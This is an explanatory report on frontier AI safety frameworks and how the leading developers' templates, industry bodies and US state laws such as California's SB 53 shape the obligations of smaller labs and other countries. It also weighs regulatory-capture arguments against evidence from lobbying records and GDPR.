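# How safety frameworks written by leading AI developers affect smaller labs and countries

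## What the frameworks are and how they reach others

A frontier safety framework is a policy in which an AI developer sets out how it will test its most capable models for severe risks, and what it will do if a model reaches a set level of risk. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) describes these documents as risk management policies that typically deal with catastrophes involving chemical or biological weapons, cyberattacks, or loss of control over an AI system. The first came from the leading developers, the few companies with the most capable models, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Each company wrote its framework voluntarily and for its own use.

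Other developers have since published their own frameworks, and lawmakers in California and the European Union now ask for similar ones. Smaller labs, which train general-purpose models with far less money and computing power, may end up following rules they had no part in writing, and so may countries that have no leading developer. Critics suspect that the leading developers gain from this, because a safety programme that a large company can easily afford may keep a newcomer out of the market.

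### The parts of a framework

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares twelve published frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Most start from a few risk areas. The most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. For each area, the developer works out a threat model, which is a plausible path from something the AI model can do to a catastrophe. The developer then uses it to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which the model would need stronger protection.

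Evaluations test how close a model is to a threshold. Safeguards are the protections a developer adds when the model reaches it. Some protect the model's weights (its trained parameters) against theft, and others limit what users can get the model to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Components of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, a brief from an industry association, recommends that developers describe in advance the safeguards they plan for each threshold, as far as they can without weakening those safeguards. Governance covers who approves a release, which outsiders check the work, and how the company revises the framework.

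Fewer frameworks include the harder commitments. METR found that all twelve include limits on deployment, but only nine set conditions for halting deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Seven commit to testing that brings out a model's full abilities, without which a reassuring result means little.

METR introduced the idea of these frameworks in 2023. Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September of that year, OpenAI followed in December with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anyone who copies one of these frameworks is copying a document that keeps changing. METR's index of them, *Published company policies*, lists eight later versions of Anthropic's policy, up to version 3.4. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues,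 2026), written with guidance from experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations, found that twelve companies published or updated a framework in 2025. Most such efforts remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some of the practices into law.

### From a test result to a release decision

The second version of OpenAI's framework, which METR quotes at length, sets two thresholds for biological and chemical risk, for example. A model reaches "High" if it gives a novice, meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools available in 2021. A model reaches "Critical" if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention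 once someone connects it to laboratory equipment.

The developer then has to measure its model's capabilities. Testers can ask the model questions designed by biologists and compare its answers with those of experts. They can also run an uplift trial, in which some novices attempt a task with the model's help and others attempt it without. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet using uplift trials, tests of how well the model could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and LAB-Bench, a public set of biology questions.

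If a model's result is below High, this risk does not block its release. At High, OpenAI does not deploy the model until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk, and it requires suitable security while development continues. At Critical, OpenAI requires safeguards against the risk during development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

Real results are rarely this clear. OpenAI judged that its deep research system, before it added safeguards, was "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) recounts that later in 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each found that their tests could not rule out that new models would help someone create a biological weapon. None of the companies had proof that the models were dangerous, but as a precaution they released them with tighter security, deployment controls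 and real-time monitoring.

If a developer must add safeguards whenever it cannot rule out a danger, tests that can rule it out become valuable, but they require biologists, trial participants and time. A smaller lab that cannot pay for good tests may have to pay for safeguards it does not need, or release a model without knowing whether it is dangerous. The leading developers face the same choice with far more money. They also chose the thresholds, and they judge under their own frameworks whether their safeguards are sufficient.

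### Four routes to outsiders

A private text can come to bind companies that did not write it in four ways.

- **Imitation.** A smaller lab adopts the leaders' template because customers, governments and other developers have come to expect a document of that kind.
- **Law.** A legislature makes the practice a duty, as California did in Senate Bill 53, under which a large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework.
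- **Conditions in contracts.** A buyer, investor or insurer can refuse to deal with a developer that has no acceptable framework.
- **Control of access.** A company with a very capable model can decide who may use it, and can make its own safety requirements a condition of use.

Only the legal route requires a vote by political representatives. The other three can produce a de facto standard, which no law imposes but which firms must in practice follow to sell, raise money or be trusted. Companies and countries with real influence over a standard's content are standard-makers, and those that have to follow it without such influence are standard-takers.

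### Why a fixed cost favours the large

A safety programme is largely a fixed cost. An uplift trial, for example, costs about the same whether the model has ten thousand users or a hundred million.

An invented example shows how the same safety spending weighs more heavily on a smaller developer. Two developers each spend $5 million a year on testers, security staff, lawyers and outside review. The smaller has revenue of $50 million, so the programme costs 10% of its revenue. The larger has revenue of $50 billion, so the same programme costs 0.01%. If the smaller developer would otherwise have kept 8% of its revenue as profit, it now loses $1 million a year. Even if the larger developer spent ten times as much because it had more models to test and more attackers to guard against, the programme would cost only 0.1% of its revenue. By contrast, a charge of 1% of revenue would cost the smaller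 developer $500,000 and the larger one $500 million, and neither would gain an advantage over the other.

"Raising Rivals' Costs", a 1983 article by the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, describes how a firm might exploit such a difference. A dominant firm can hurt its competitors without undercutting them if it can raise their costs. They then sell less, and the market price rises. The dominant firm gains as long as the price rises by more than its own cost per unit does, so it may welcome a rule that costs it money.

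George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek regulation for their own benefit. A favourable rule brings large gains to a few firms, which gives them good reason to organise and lobby for it. Its costs are spread across many customers, who mostly do not notice. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry succeeds in shaping its own rules to its advantage. Bruce Yandle later added that such firms often have honest allies. In his example, Baptists supported a ban on Sunday liquor sales for moral reasons, and bootleggers supported it because it closed their legal competitors for the day.

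The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, applies this to AI. It casts safety advocates as the Baptists, many of them undoubtedly sincere, and large developers as the bootleggers. It says the developers have further advantages because they know more about the technology than the lawmakers who consult them and are already organised politically, whereas people who have not yet started a company have no lobbyist.

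R Street argues from theory and does not measure what a framework costs anyone. It reports that technical leadership has passed among five or six companies, with another ten close behind, and that quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80% since 2023. R Street sees this competition as the reason incumbents want protection, but it is also a sign that the early frameworks had not closed the market. The institute prefers private governance by voluntary standards bodies and insurers, but this would not settle the matter because the leading developers' documents can reach smaller labs through those same channels.

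People who make this argument also tend to conflate two kinds of cost. Every developer has to pay for the $5 million programme, though larger ones can afford it more easily. Other costs fall only on newcomers. Suppose a rule exempted every model already on sale, or approval depended on tests that only established developers could obtain. A newcomer would then be at a disadvantage even if it were as rich as its rivals. Stigler reserved the term "barrier to entry" for costs that only newcomers bear, while a wider usage includes any cost or condition that weighs more heavily on newcomers than on firms already in the market. The wider usage fits the complaint about frameworks better, but the distinction still matters for remedies. An exemption for small firms, or a testing service shared by many labs, helps with a cost that every developer bears. Neither does much about a rule that favours established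 developers, which has to be changed directly.

### Evidence from lobbying and from privacy law

If the theory is right, large firms should ask for stricter rules more often than small ones. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *Lobbying for Regulations*, tested this on American lobbying disclosures from 1999 to 2020. In their model, a stricter rule raises every firm's costs and drives out the least productive firms, whose customers go to the survivors. Large firms gain on balance when the rule mainly raises fixed costs, but neither large nor small firms have a reason to lobby for a rule that raises only the cost of each unit sold.

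The two economists began with about 2.3 million lobbying reports, kept those about relevant kinds of regulation, and matched 127,850 to companies in a database of listed firms. Few reports state plainly what the company wants, and searching for words like "support" is misleading because a company may support a resolution against a rule. So they read 3,086 reports by hand. They judged that 1,434 favoured stricter regulation and 387 opposed it, and could not classify the other 1,265. They used these reports to train two computer models, the better of which was right 86% of the time. They then compared firms within the same sector and year.

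Larger firms were more likely to support regulation, whether the economists measured size by sales, employment or market share, and the link with sales was stronger in concentrated industries. But in the 2024 draft's preferred estimates, a doubling of sales was associated with a rise of only about a tenth of a percentage point in the probability of support.

The newer version of the paper, *Lobbying for Regulations* (Macedoni and Weinberger, 2026), draws on over 20,000 reports and finds a much larger effect in the same direction. In a newsletter article about this work, Macedoni and Weinberger report a difference of 12 percentage points between firms at the 25th and 75th percentiles of sales, holding capital constant. Because the result changed so much between versions, it is better evidence that the tendency exists than of how strong it is. The link remained after checks for three other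 explanations: that large firms lobby to shape the rules, to advertise their quality or to improve their reputation.

Among these firms, those with heavy debts and equipment that is hard to repurpose tended to oppose regulation, while those rich in intangible assets such as intellectual property tended to support it. This pattern is hard to apply to leading AI developers because they can fit both descriptions. They own valuable research, and Bengio and colleagues note that the industry has announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres.

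Lobbying shows what firms want, but the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law enforced from 25 May 2018, offers better evidence of how a rule affects a market. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) followed more than 27,000 popular websites through that year. Their software visited each site as a user in France would and recorded which outside vendors the site used for advertising, hosting, audience measurement and similar services.

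One week after enforcement began, the websites' use of vendors had fallen by 15%. The sites were more likely to keep the biggest vendors than the small ones, and the researchers' measure of market concentration rose by 17%, largely to the benefit of Google and Facebook. By the end of 2018, total vendor use and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. But in advertising, which regulators watched most closely, vendor use was still 6% lower than before the law and concentration was 6.3% higher. *Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science*, has the same main findings.

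The rebound is hard to interpret. Vendor use had been growing for years, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean group of unaffected websites to help them separate that growth from the effect of the law. European regulators also issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have relaxed when they saw no penalties. The researchers knew which vendors supplied each website but not what they charged, so they could not tell whether the larger vendors used their position to raise prices.

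The customers' behaviour carries over best to AI. The websites chose which vendors to drop, and the researchers suggest that a business may favour a large vendor because its product is better or because its compliance looks safer. A small vendor could therefore lose business without failing any legal test. A hospital or bank that is accountable for the AI model it uses may reason the same way and buy from a developer whose framework its lawyers have heard of.

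### What defenders of the frameworks reply

A lab that writes a safety policy now can start from a draft, whereas Anthropic had almost nothing to copy when it worked out its first. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework* (2025) is a public-domain sample document drawn mainly from the European Union's code of practice. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are not yet among the most capable, and it starts with preliminary, low-cost evaluations. METR also offers to advise labs that are considering a policy. These resources make a common format cheaper to follow than a dozen different ones would be, but they save mostly on drafting. Labs must still pay for uplift trials, security staff and monitoring, which probably make up most of the cost.

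Defenders can also say that a company's motive for supporting a rule doesn't show what the rule will do. Macedoni and Weinberger recall that when Congress debated federal regulation of tobacco in 2009, the maker of Marlboro supported it, smaller cigarette companies fought it, and critics called it the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". The critics may have been right about the company's motive, but that would not make cigarettes less harmful or show whether the law helped smokers. Likewise, people who care only about safety can write a rule that ruins small firms.

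A safeguard can address a real danger and also benefit the developer commercially. Three developers tightened their safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help someone make a biological weapon. If that worry was justified, the safeguards were worth having, even if they also made it more expensive to compete with those companies. The entry-barrier argument is stronger when a requirement applies to labs whose models are nowhere near having the dangerous ability. METR's template for such labs avoids much of this problem by starting with cheap tests and reserving heavier measures for models that turn out to need them.

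## How smaller labs came to adopt the leaders' template

In early 2024, only a few companies had written their own frontier safety frameworks. On 21 May that year, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish them. Nine of the sixteen were American. TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists the other seven as Cohere (Canada), Mistral (France), Naver and Samsung (South Korea), G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute (United Arab Emirates), and Zhipu (China).

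### The promise made at Seoul

The governments called the agreement the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company agreed to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable, check how close its models were to them, and explain how it would keep the risk below them. If no safeguard could do that, the company would not develop or deploy the model. It also had to publish a framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

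Anthropic and OpenAI had built their own policies around similar steps the year before. In the UK government's press release for the event, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, Anna Makanju, welcomed the commitments as a way to spread practices "like the Preparedness Framework OpenAI adopted last year". According to *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025), AI developers also helped to shape the commitments they then signed.

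The smaller signatories were therefore joining a scheme whose central ideas came from the leaders. But they joined voluntarily, and each company could choose whether to define its thresholds by a model's abilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting where people would use it. The commitments also cover only frontier models, meaning those that match or exceed the most advanced existing ones, so a lab whose models trailed the leaders' could argue that it did not need a framework.

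The first frameworks were about rare, very large disasters, but Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, emphasized other risks from the start. In his statement for the UK government, he named misinformation, data security, bias and human oversight as the most pressing concerns, and he wanted companies to concentrate on the risks most likely to cause problems.

### Who published and who did not

Four more companies signed after Seoul, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of the published documents, shows that Cohere, G42, Naver and the coding-model start-up Magic had published frameworks by March 2025. Seven signatories had missed the deadline: Mistral, Inflection AI, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI, MiniMax and NVIDIA. NVIDIA had published a framework by December 2025, but METR still listed the other six as having none.

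Four of the ten smaller labs had a framework by the end of 2025, compared with eight of the ten larger companies. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, whose framework covers AI that runs on its devices.

This gap fits the idea that the burden of a framework outweighs its benefits for a small lab. But a lab may also not write one because it faces no consequences for going without. Inflection co-founder Reid Hoffman said in May 2024 that the company looked forward to discussing its safety framework in France, but nineteen months later METR listed no framework from Inflection.

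### What G42, Naver and Cohere took from the template

METR breaks the template into nine elements, and the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind contain all nine. This is unsurprising because METR began its comparison in August 2024 with only three policies. The smaller labs' frameworks vary much more.

| Element | Three leading developers | G42 | Naver | Cohere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
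| Capability thresholds | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Security of model weights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Limits on deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conditions for halting development | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Testing that brings out full abilities | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Schedule for evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Accountability | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
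| Procedure for updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A "no" means only that METR did not find the element in the document. The lab may still do it in practice.

G42, an Emirati AI company, copied the whole structure. Its framework covers two dangers, biological threats and offensive cyber abilities. A model reaches one of the biological thresholds if it could enable someone with only introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's framework sets a similar threshold at significant help for people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree. G42 also added a promise to develop safeguards for biological design tools, which are specialised models for biological research.

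Campos (2025), the founder of the risk management organisation SaferAI, says in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI co-wrote G42's framework. A lab can evidently get the complete template without employing a large policy team, though it then has to run the tests it has promised.

Naver, a South Korean internet company, kept the leaders' concern with loss of control and biochemical weapons but adopted less of the rest of their template. It says when it will evaluate its models and when it would halt a release, but METR found no capability thresholds in Naver's framework and no commitment to secure model weights.

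Cohere's framework differs from the leaders' template in both the risks it covers and its structure. METR notes that it stresses domain-specific risks, meaning harms tied to particular uses of a model. Cohere divides these into malicious use, such as malware and child sexual exploitation, and harmful outputs, such as insecure code or results that discriminate illegally. This focus makes sense for a company that sells to businesses, since a bank that uses a language model to write software is more likely to suffer from insecure code than from a pathogen. But the framework omits capability thresholds, the template's central mechanism, so no test result can oblige Cohere to stop.

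### Mistral's practice without a published framework

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) reported that in July 2025 Mistral offered only a framework for moderating what users typed into its models, with no further testing of capabilities. That description is now out of date. Mistral has published commitments on preventing child sexual abuse material, and in August 2026 it introduced Shieldstral, a small open-weight model for detecting harmful content. In October it had outsiders test the cyber abilities of its new flagship, Mistral Large 4, before it released the weights.

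Mistral does not appear to have published a framework with thresholds for severe risks since METR's December list. It may have an unpublished one. Özcan and colleagues report that Mistral committed to the European Union's code of practice, and METR (2025) notes in its annotated sample that signatories commit to adopting a safety and security framework.

Mistral released Large 4 in stages. On 6 October 2026 it opened a preview on its online service, where it monitored use and automatically blocked malicious requests, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral dévoile Mistral Large 4 et sa recette magique*. Selected cybersecurity companies and state authorities tested the model through a second, private service. Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami* adds that their version had less moderation and extended cyber abilities. On 29 October Mistral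 published the weights of an improved version.

Mistral did not publish the variant it built for advanced security work such as penetration testing, in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses. Le Café du Geek's *Mistral Large 4 dévoile ses poids* (2026) reports that only hand-picked partners can use this variant, under contract, and only on systems they own or have explicit permission to test. The first European partner is Orange Cyberdefense.

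OpenAI and Anthropic also restrict their most cyber-capable systems. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, called the American safety debate "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors" in an interview reported by Constantin (2026) in *'A cover for the negligence'*. He also dismissed American executives' warnings of an existential threat as self-serving, according to Cybernews' *Mistral unveils Le Chonk as alternative to top AI models*.

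Mistral acknowledges that a model that can find security flaws can also help someone exploit them, and a company that takes this risk seriously may well decide to restrict access without copying another lab. Mistral's practice is therefore better evidence that the leaders' safeguards address a real problem than that their documents influence smaller labs.

The restriction can only work until the weights are public, though. After that, "it's impossible to contain access", Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, says in CNA's *Mistral AI publicly releases Large 4, targets cybersecurity users*. Mistral claims that the public model refuses 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, but Özcan and colleagues point out that people can remove such safeguards by training an open-weight model further.

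The public model is also strong. Tom's Hardware's *Independent tests rank Mistral's new trillion-parameter Large 4 the best AI model* reports that even the preview scored 82% on an independent test of finding and fixing software flaws, though it scored 16% on another cyber test. Mistral has not published a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell what score would have led it to withhold the weights.

### The Frontier Model Forum and the choice of risks

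The leading developers work on the template together in the Frontier Model Forum. Its four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced in July 2023 that they would admit organisations that develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and are willing to contribute to the Forum's work. A smaller lab can show that commitment and contribute to the work, but it cannot develop frontier models without an enormous amount of computing power.

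The Frontier Model Forum's *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks* names six Forum members, the four founders plus Amazon and Meta. All six are American and have a safety framework. The list does not include Cohere, Mistral, G42, Naver, xAI or any Chinese developer.

The report has no legal force, but it goes a long way towards settling which risks belong in a framework. The Forum recommends frameworks for dangers with four features:

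- the model adds to the risk that already exists;
- the harm would be severe and on a large scale;
- there is a credible path to it;
- it could happen very fast or be impossible to reverse.

The Forum sees a consensus forming around chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyberattacks and advanced autonomous behaviour, such as systems that rapidly improve themselves. Each member's framework covers at least two of these areas. Most of the risks that worry Cohere fall outside them. The Forum has a reason to focus on these extreme dangers, since governments everywhere recognise them, while views of other AI harms may differ between cultures. However, the six companies that chose this focus all come from one country.

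The Forum describes a second threshold for deciding whether a model that has crossed a capability threshold has safeguards good enough for release or further training.

The Forum's members have not agreed on what to compare a model with. A developer can use a fixed baseline, such as the tools available in a particular year, or assess how much risk its model adds to what other models already make possible. The Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while others continue with weaker safeguards, and that a baseline that shifts as other models are released invites "risk creep", in which everyone gradually accepts more danger.

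Under a moving baseline, which measures risk against models already on the market, a smaller lab that releases a model no more capable than those adds little risk and may need few new safeguards. That advantage shrinks if the leaders restrict access to their strongest models, because a smaller lab that then published the weights of a similar model would add a great deal of risk, even though it was not the first to build one.

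### How outsiders grade the frameworks

SaferAI graded twelve frameworks in December 2025 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It used 65 weighted criteria based on risk management principles from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs the whole process. SaferAI scored every framework on every criterion and gave quotations and reasons for each of the 780 scores.

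Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, so even the leaders could improve a lot by adopting practices from the others.

Cohere placed where it did partly because the researchers were grading plans for managing catastrophic risks, and Cohere had written mainly about other kinds. They also graded what companies had put on paper, and whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, so a lab that works carefully but writes little would do badly. G42's grade also warrants some caution, because SaferAI had helped to write its framework.

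Some of the criteria seem to favour companies with large staffs. A company earns points for having an executive risk officer, an internal audit function and board oversight. A lab of fifty people would struggle to maintain an audit team independent of the people it audited.

But large companies do not earn these points automatically. Only Anthropic described a role like the executive risk officer in detail, which earned it 75%. Microsoft, one of the largest companies in the world, received 25%, the same as Cohere and G42. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, including at least three of the larger ones, since only four of the twelve are smaller labs.

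Other points depend more on expertise than on staff size. All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words like "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A small lab could outscore every leader on that criterion by setting and publishing a clear limit.

A second study, *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), covers products built on the models. It examined 30 AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. The researchers collected 45 pieces of public information about each agent and gave the developers four weeks to correct errors. They found references to safety frameworks such as the leaders' own for 15 agents, and no framework for 10.

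Those figures probably make frameworks look more common than they are. To enter the index, an agent had to attract a lot of public interest or have a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had some other mark of significance. Signing the Seoul commitments or belonging to the Frontier Model Forum counted as such a mark, so the index was more likely to include developers that had already promised a framework. Smaller companies outside the index may well be less likely to have one.

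Nearly all of the 30 agents also run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. A company that builds on one of these models depends on its developer's framework, whether or not the company has written its own. But testing the underlying model is different from testing the finished agent, and Staufer and colleagues found agent-specific safety evaluations for only four agents.

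### When the authors change their texts

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all issued new versions of their safety frameworks between April and September 2025, according to dates in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Treatment* (2025). The Seoul commitments allow such changes if the company explains them publicly. Stelling and colleagues found that some revisions weakened earlier commitments without clear justification. They also found that without a log of changes, outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible correction from a weakened commitment.

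Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026 with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. A lab that had copied the pledge from version 2.2 now had a stricter written commitment than Anthropic did.

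Such a lab can revise its own text, but someone has to follow the leaders' changes, decide which to adopt and explain the result to customers. Copying from METR's sample framework avoids some of this work. METR revised the sample in November 2025 to fit the European code and California's law, and also offers it in French and Chinese. A lab that starts from the sample will have to revise its framework when the law changes, but need not do so whenever Anthropic revises its own.

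Coggins and colleagues read the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework as allowing the chief executive to reject the recommendations of the company's internal safety group and deploy systems with more dangerous capabilities than the framework would normally permit, especially if other developers have done so. A board committee oversees these decisions, but the chief executive helped lead that committee at the time of the analysis.

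One argument for such a clause is that a company that holds back after a rival has released an equally dangerous model may lose customers without making anyone safer. The risk is that several companies will reason this way at once. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks measure risk relative to competitors, and they warn that standards could fall across the industry as a result. If a smaller lab copied OpenAI's clause, how strict its rules were would depend on what the leaders did, so it would still be taking its standards from them even if it had written the rest of its framework itself.

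### Whether going without has cost a lab business

There is no known documented case of a lab losing customers, investors or launches because it lacked a safety framework, and the most prominent labs without one appear to have avoided such losses. This suggests that frameworks have not yet become a de facto standard.

Mistral has no public safety framework, but according to Cybernews it raised €3 billion in its latest funding round. Microsoft and NVIDIA have frameworks of their own, and they still offer Mistral's Large 4 model through their services.

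On the day Mistral released the weights, Cohere announced the first part of a funding round that could reach 7 billion Canadian dollars, at a valuation of 35.7 billion. The Canadian government plans to contribute up to 1.6 billion in stages. Le Café du Geek reports that, in return, Cohere will keep its headquarters in Canada and invest 1.7 billion in computing capacity there by 2030. The outlet mentions no condition about safety frameworks. SaferAI had given Cohere the lowest grade of the twelve.

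The leaders' caution has even brought Mistral some business. Its chief science officer, Guillaume Lample, told Journal du Net that customers who needed closed models for cyber defence had complained of limited access or none. Mistral offered them a model they could run themselves. For these customers at least, the effect was the opposite of what the theory of raising rivals' costs predicts.

These cases are limited evidence. Some lost business would never become public, because a hospital that leaves a supplier off its shortlist has no need to announce it. Mistral and Cohere are also the best known of the smaller labs, and both attract governments and companies that want an alternative to American and Chinese AI. Buyers could be much less forgiving of a little-known start-up without government backing, and nobody seems to have studied how such companies fare.

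## State laws in the United States that require a framework

California, New York and Illinois each require the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow their own safety frameworks. None of the three sets the level of risk at which a developer must stop.

This gives legal force to promises that companies used to make only to the public. In August 2026, for example, OpenAI said its unreleased Astra model posed a critical cybersecurity risk under the company's own framework, according to *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026). If OpenAI had continued developing Astra without the safeguards the framework requires at that level, it would have broken its own policy and could have broken California law.

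### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's first attempt, SB 1047, was much stricter. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares it with later bills. SB 1047 covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost at least $100 million in computing. It also covered fine-tuned models, which are existing models trained further, if the fine-tuning took at least 10^25 operations and cost at least $10 million. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and the companies that rented them computing power to verify their customers' identities.

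Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, after strong opposition from industry. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when "smaller, specialized models may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". A year later he signed SB 53, which also leaves out smaller models. The legislature acknowledged this in the bill's findings, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces. Lawmakers wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but expected they might need another law if those companies' models became dangerous.

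The findings also state that the major developers had already made frameworks an "industry best practice". New York's legislature used almost the same words. CSIS found that bills close to existing industry practice tended to pass while more demanding ones failed. It also found that Anthropic had published a proposal for lawmakers while they were debating the main bills. Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI were among the companies that commented on most of these texts. CSIS thinks that companies, officials and researchers influenced one another, rather than one group dictating to the rest, but it notes that the Global South had no say in the process.

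Three advocacy groups, Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project, sponsored SB 53, rather than the leading developers (California Legislature, 2025). Winshell (2025) reports in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying weakened the bill. One version required outside audits from 2030, a date a California State Assembly committee chose to give the young auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers later removed the requirement. New York's bill also lost its audit requirement after fierce opposition.

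The industry was pushing for weaker rules, which counts against the theory that large firms want strict rules in order to hurt small ones. A milder version of the theory is still plausible, in which a leading developer loses little by accepting a duty it already meets and can still oppose duties that would burden it.

### What SB 53 requires of three invented labs

Under SB 53, a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it starts training a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. It becomes a "large frontier developer" if it also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

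**Alder** trains its best model with 5 × 10^25 operations and has revenue of $40 million. It has no duties under SB 53, and would have none even if its revenue were $4 billion.

**Birch** trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and has revenue of $80 million. It does not need a framework, but it must:

- publish a short report when it releases the model, giving its website, a way to contact the company, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions;
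- report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger;
- make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models;
- refrain from silencing or punishing safety staff who report a serious danger or a breach of the law, and tell them about their rights.

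**Cedar** uses the same amount of computation as Birch but has revenue of $600 million. It has all of Birch's duties, and it must also:

- write, publish and follow a framework covering ten topics, including risk thresholds, safeguards, outside assessment, the security of model weights and the risks of using models inside the company;
- review the framework every year, and publish any material change within 30 days with a justification;
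- add summaries of its risk assessments to the release report, and say how far outside evaluators were involved;
- send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use, normally every three months;
- give safety staff an anonymous way to raise concerns, with monthly updates on what the company is doing about them.

Only Cedar faces the law's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can pursue it. An employee of either Birch or Cedar could still sue over retaliation, and a court could make the lab pay the employee's legal fees.

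A catastrophic risk, for this purpose, is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Most of the harms in Cohere's framework, such as insecure code and illegal discrimination, would not normally qualify.

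Cedar has considerable freedom in what it writes. It has to describe how it sets thresholds, but no official tells it where to put them. Because the attorney general can enforce a precise promise more easily than a vague one, a cautious lawyer might advise Cedar to promise less. Cedar can also weaken its framework later if it publishes its reasons. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, after SB 53 had taken effect, and nothing in the law prohibited this.

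The ten topics include how a developer takes account of "industry-consensus best practices". A new lab that reaches Cedar's size will probably look for that consensus in documents from the Frontier Model Forum and its members. The leading developers' choices can therefore influence the new lab, even though the law does not name those developers.

### What New York and Illinois added

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally used training costs to decide who was covered. *New York's RAISE Act* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that when the governor signed the bill, she and legislative leaders agreed to replace this with California's revenue test. Pozza, Scott and White (2026) date the signing to 19 December 2025 and the final amendment to 27 March 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor of Illinois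 signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026.

All three laws now use the thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million. The table gives the main differences for a large developer.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty begins | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
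| Yearly outside audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones | $1 million, then $3 million for later ones |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Share of the state's running costs | No | Yes | Yes |

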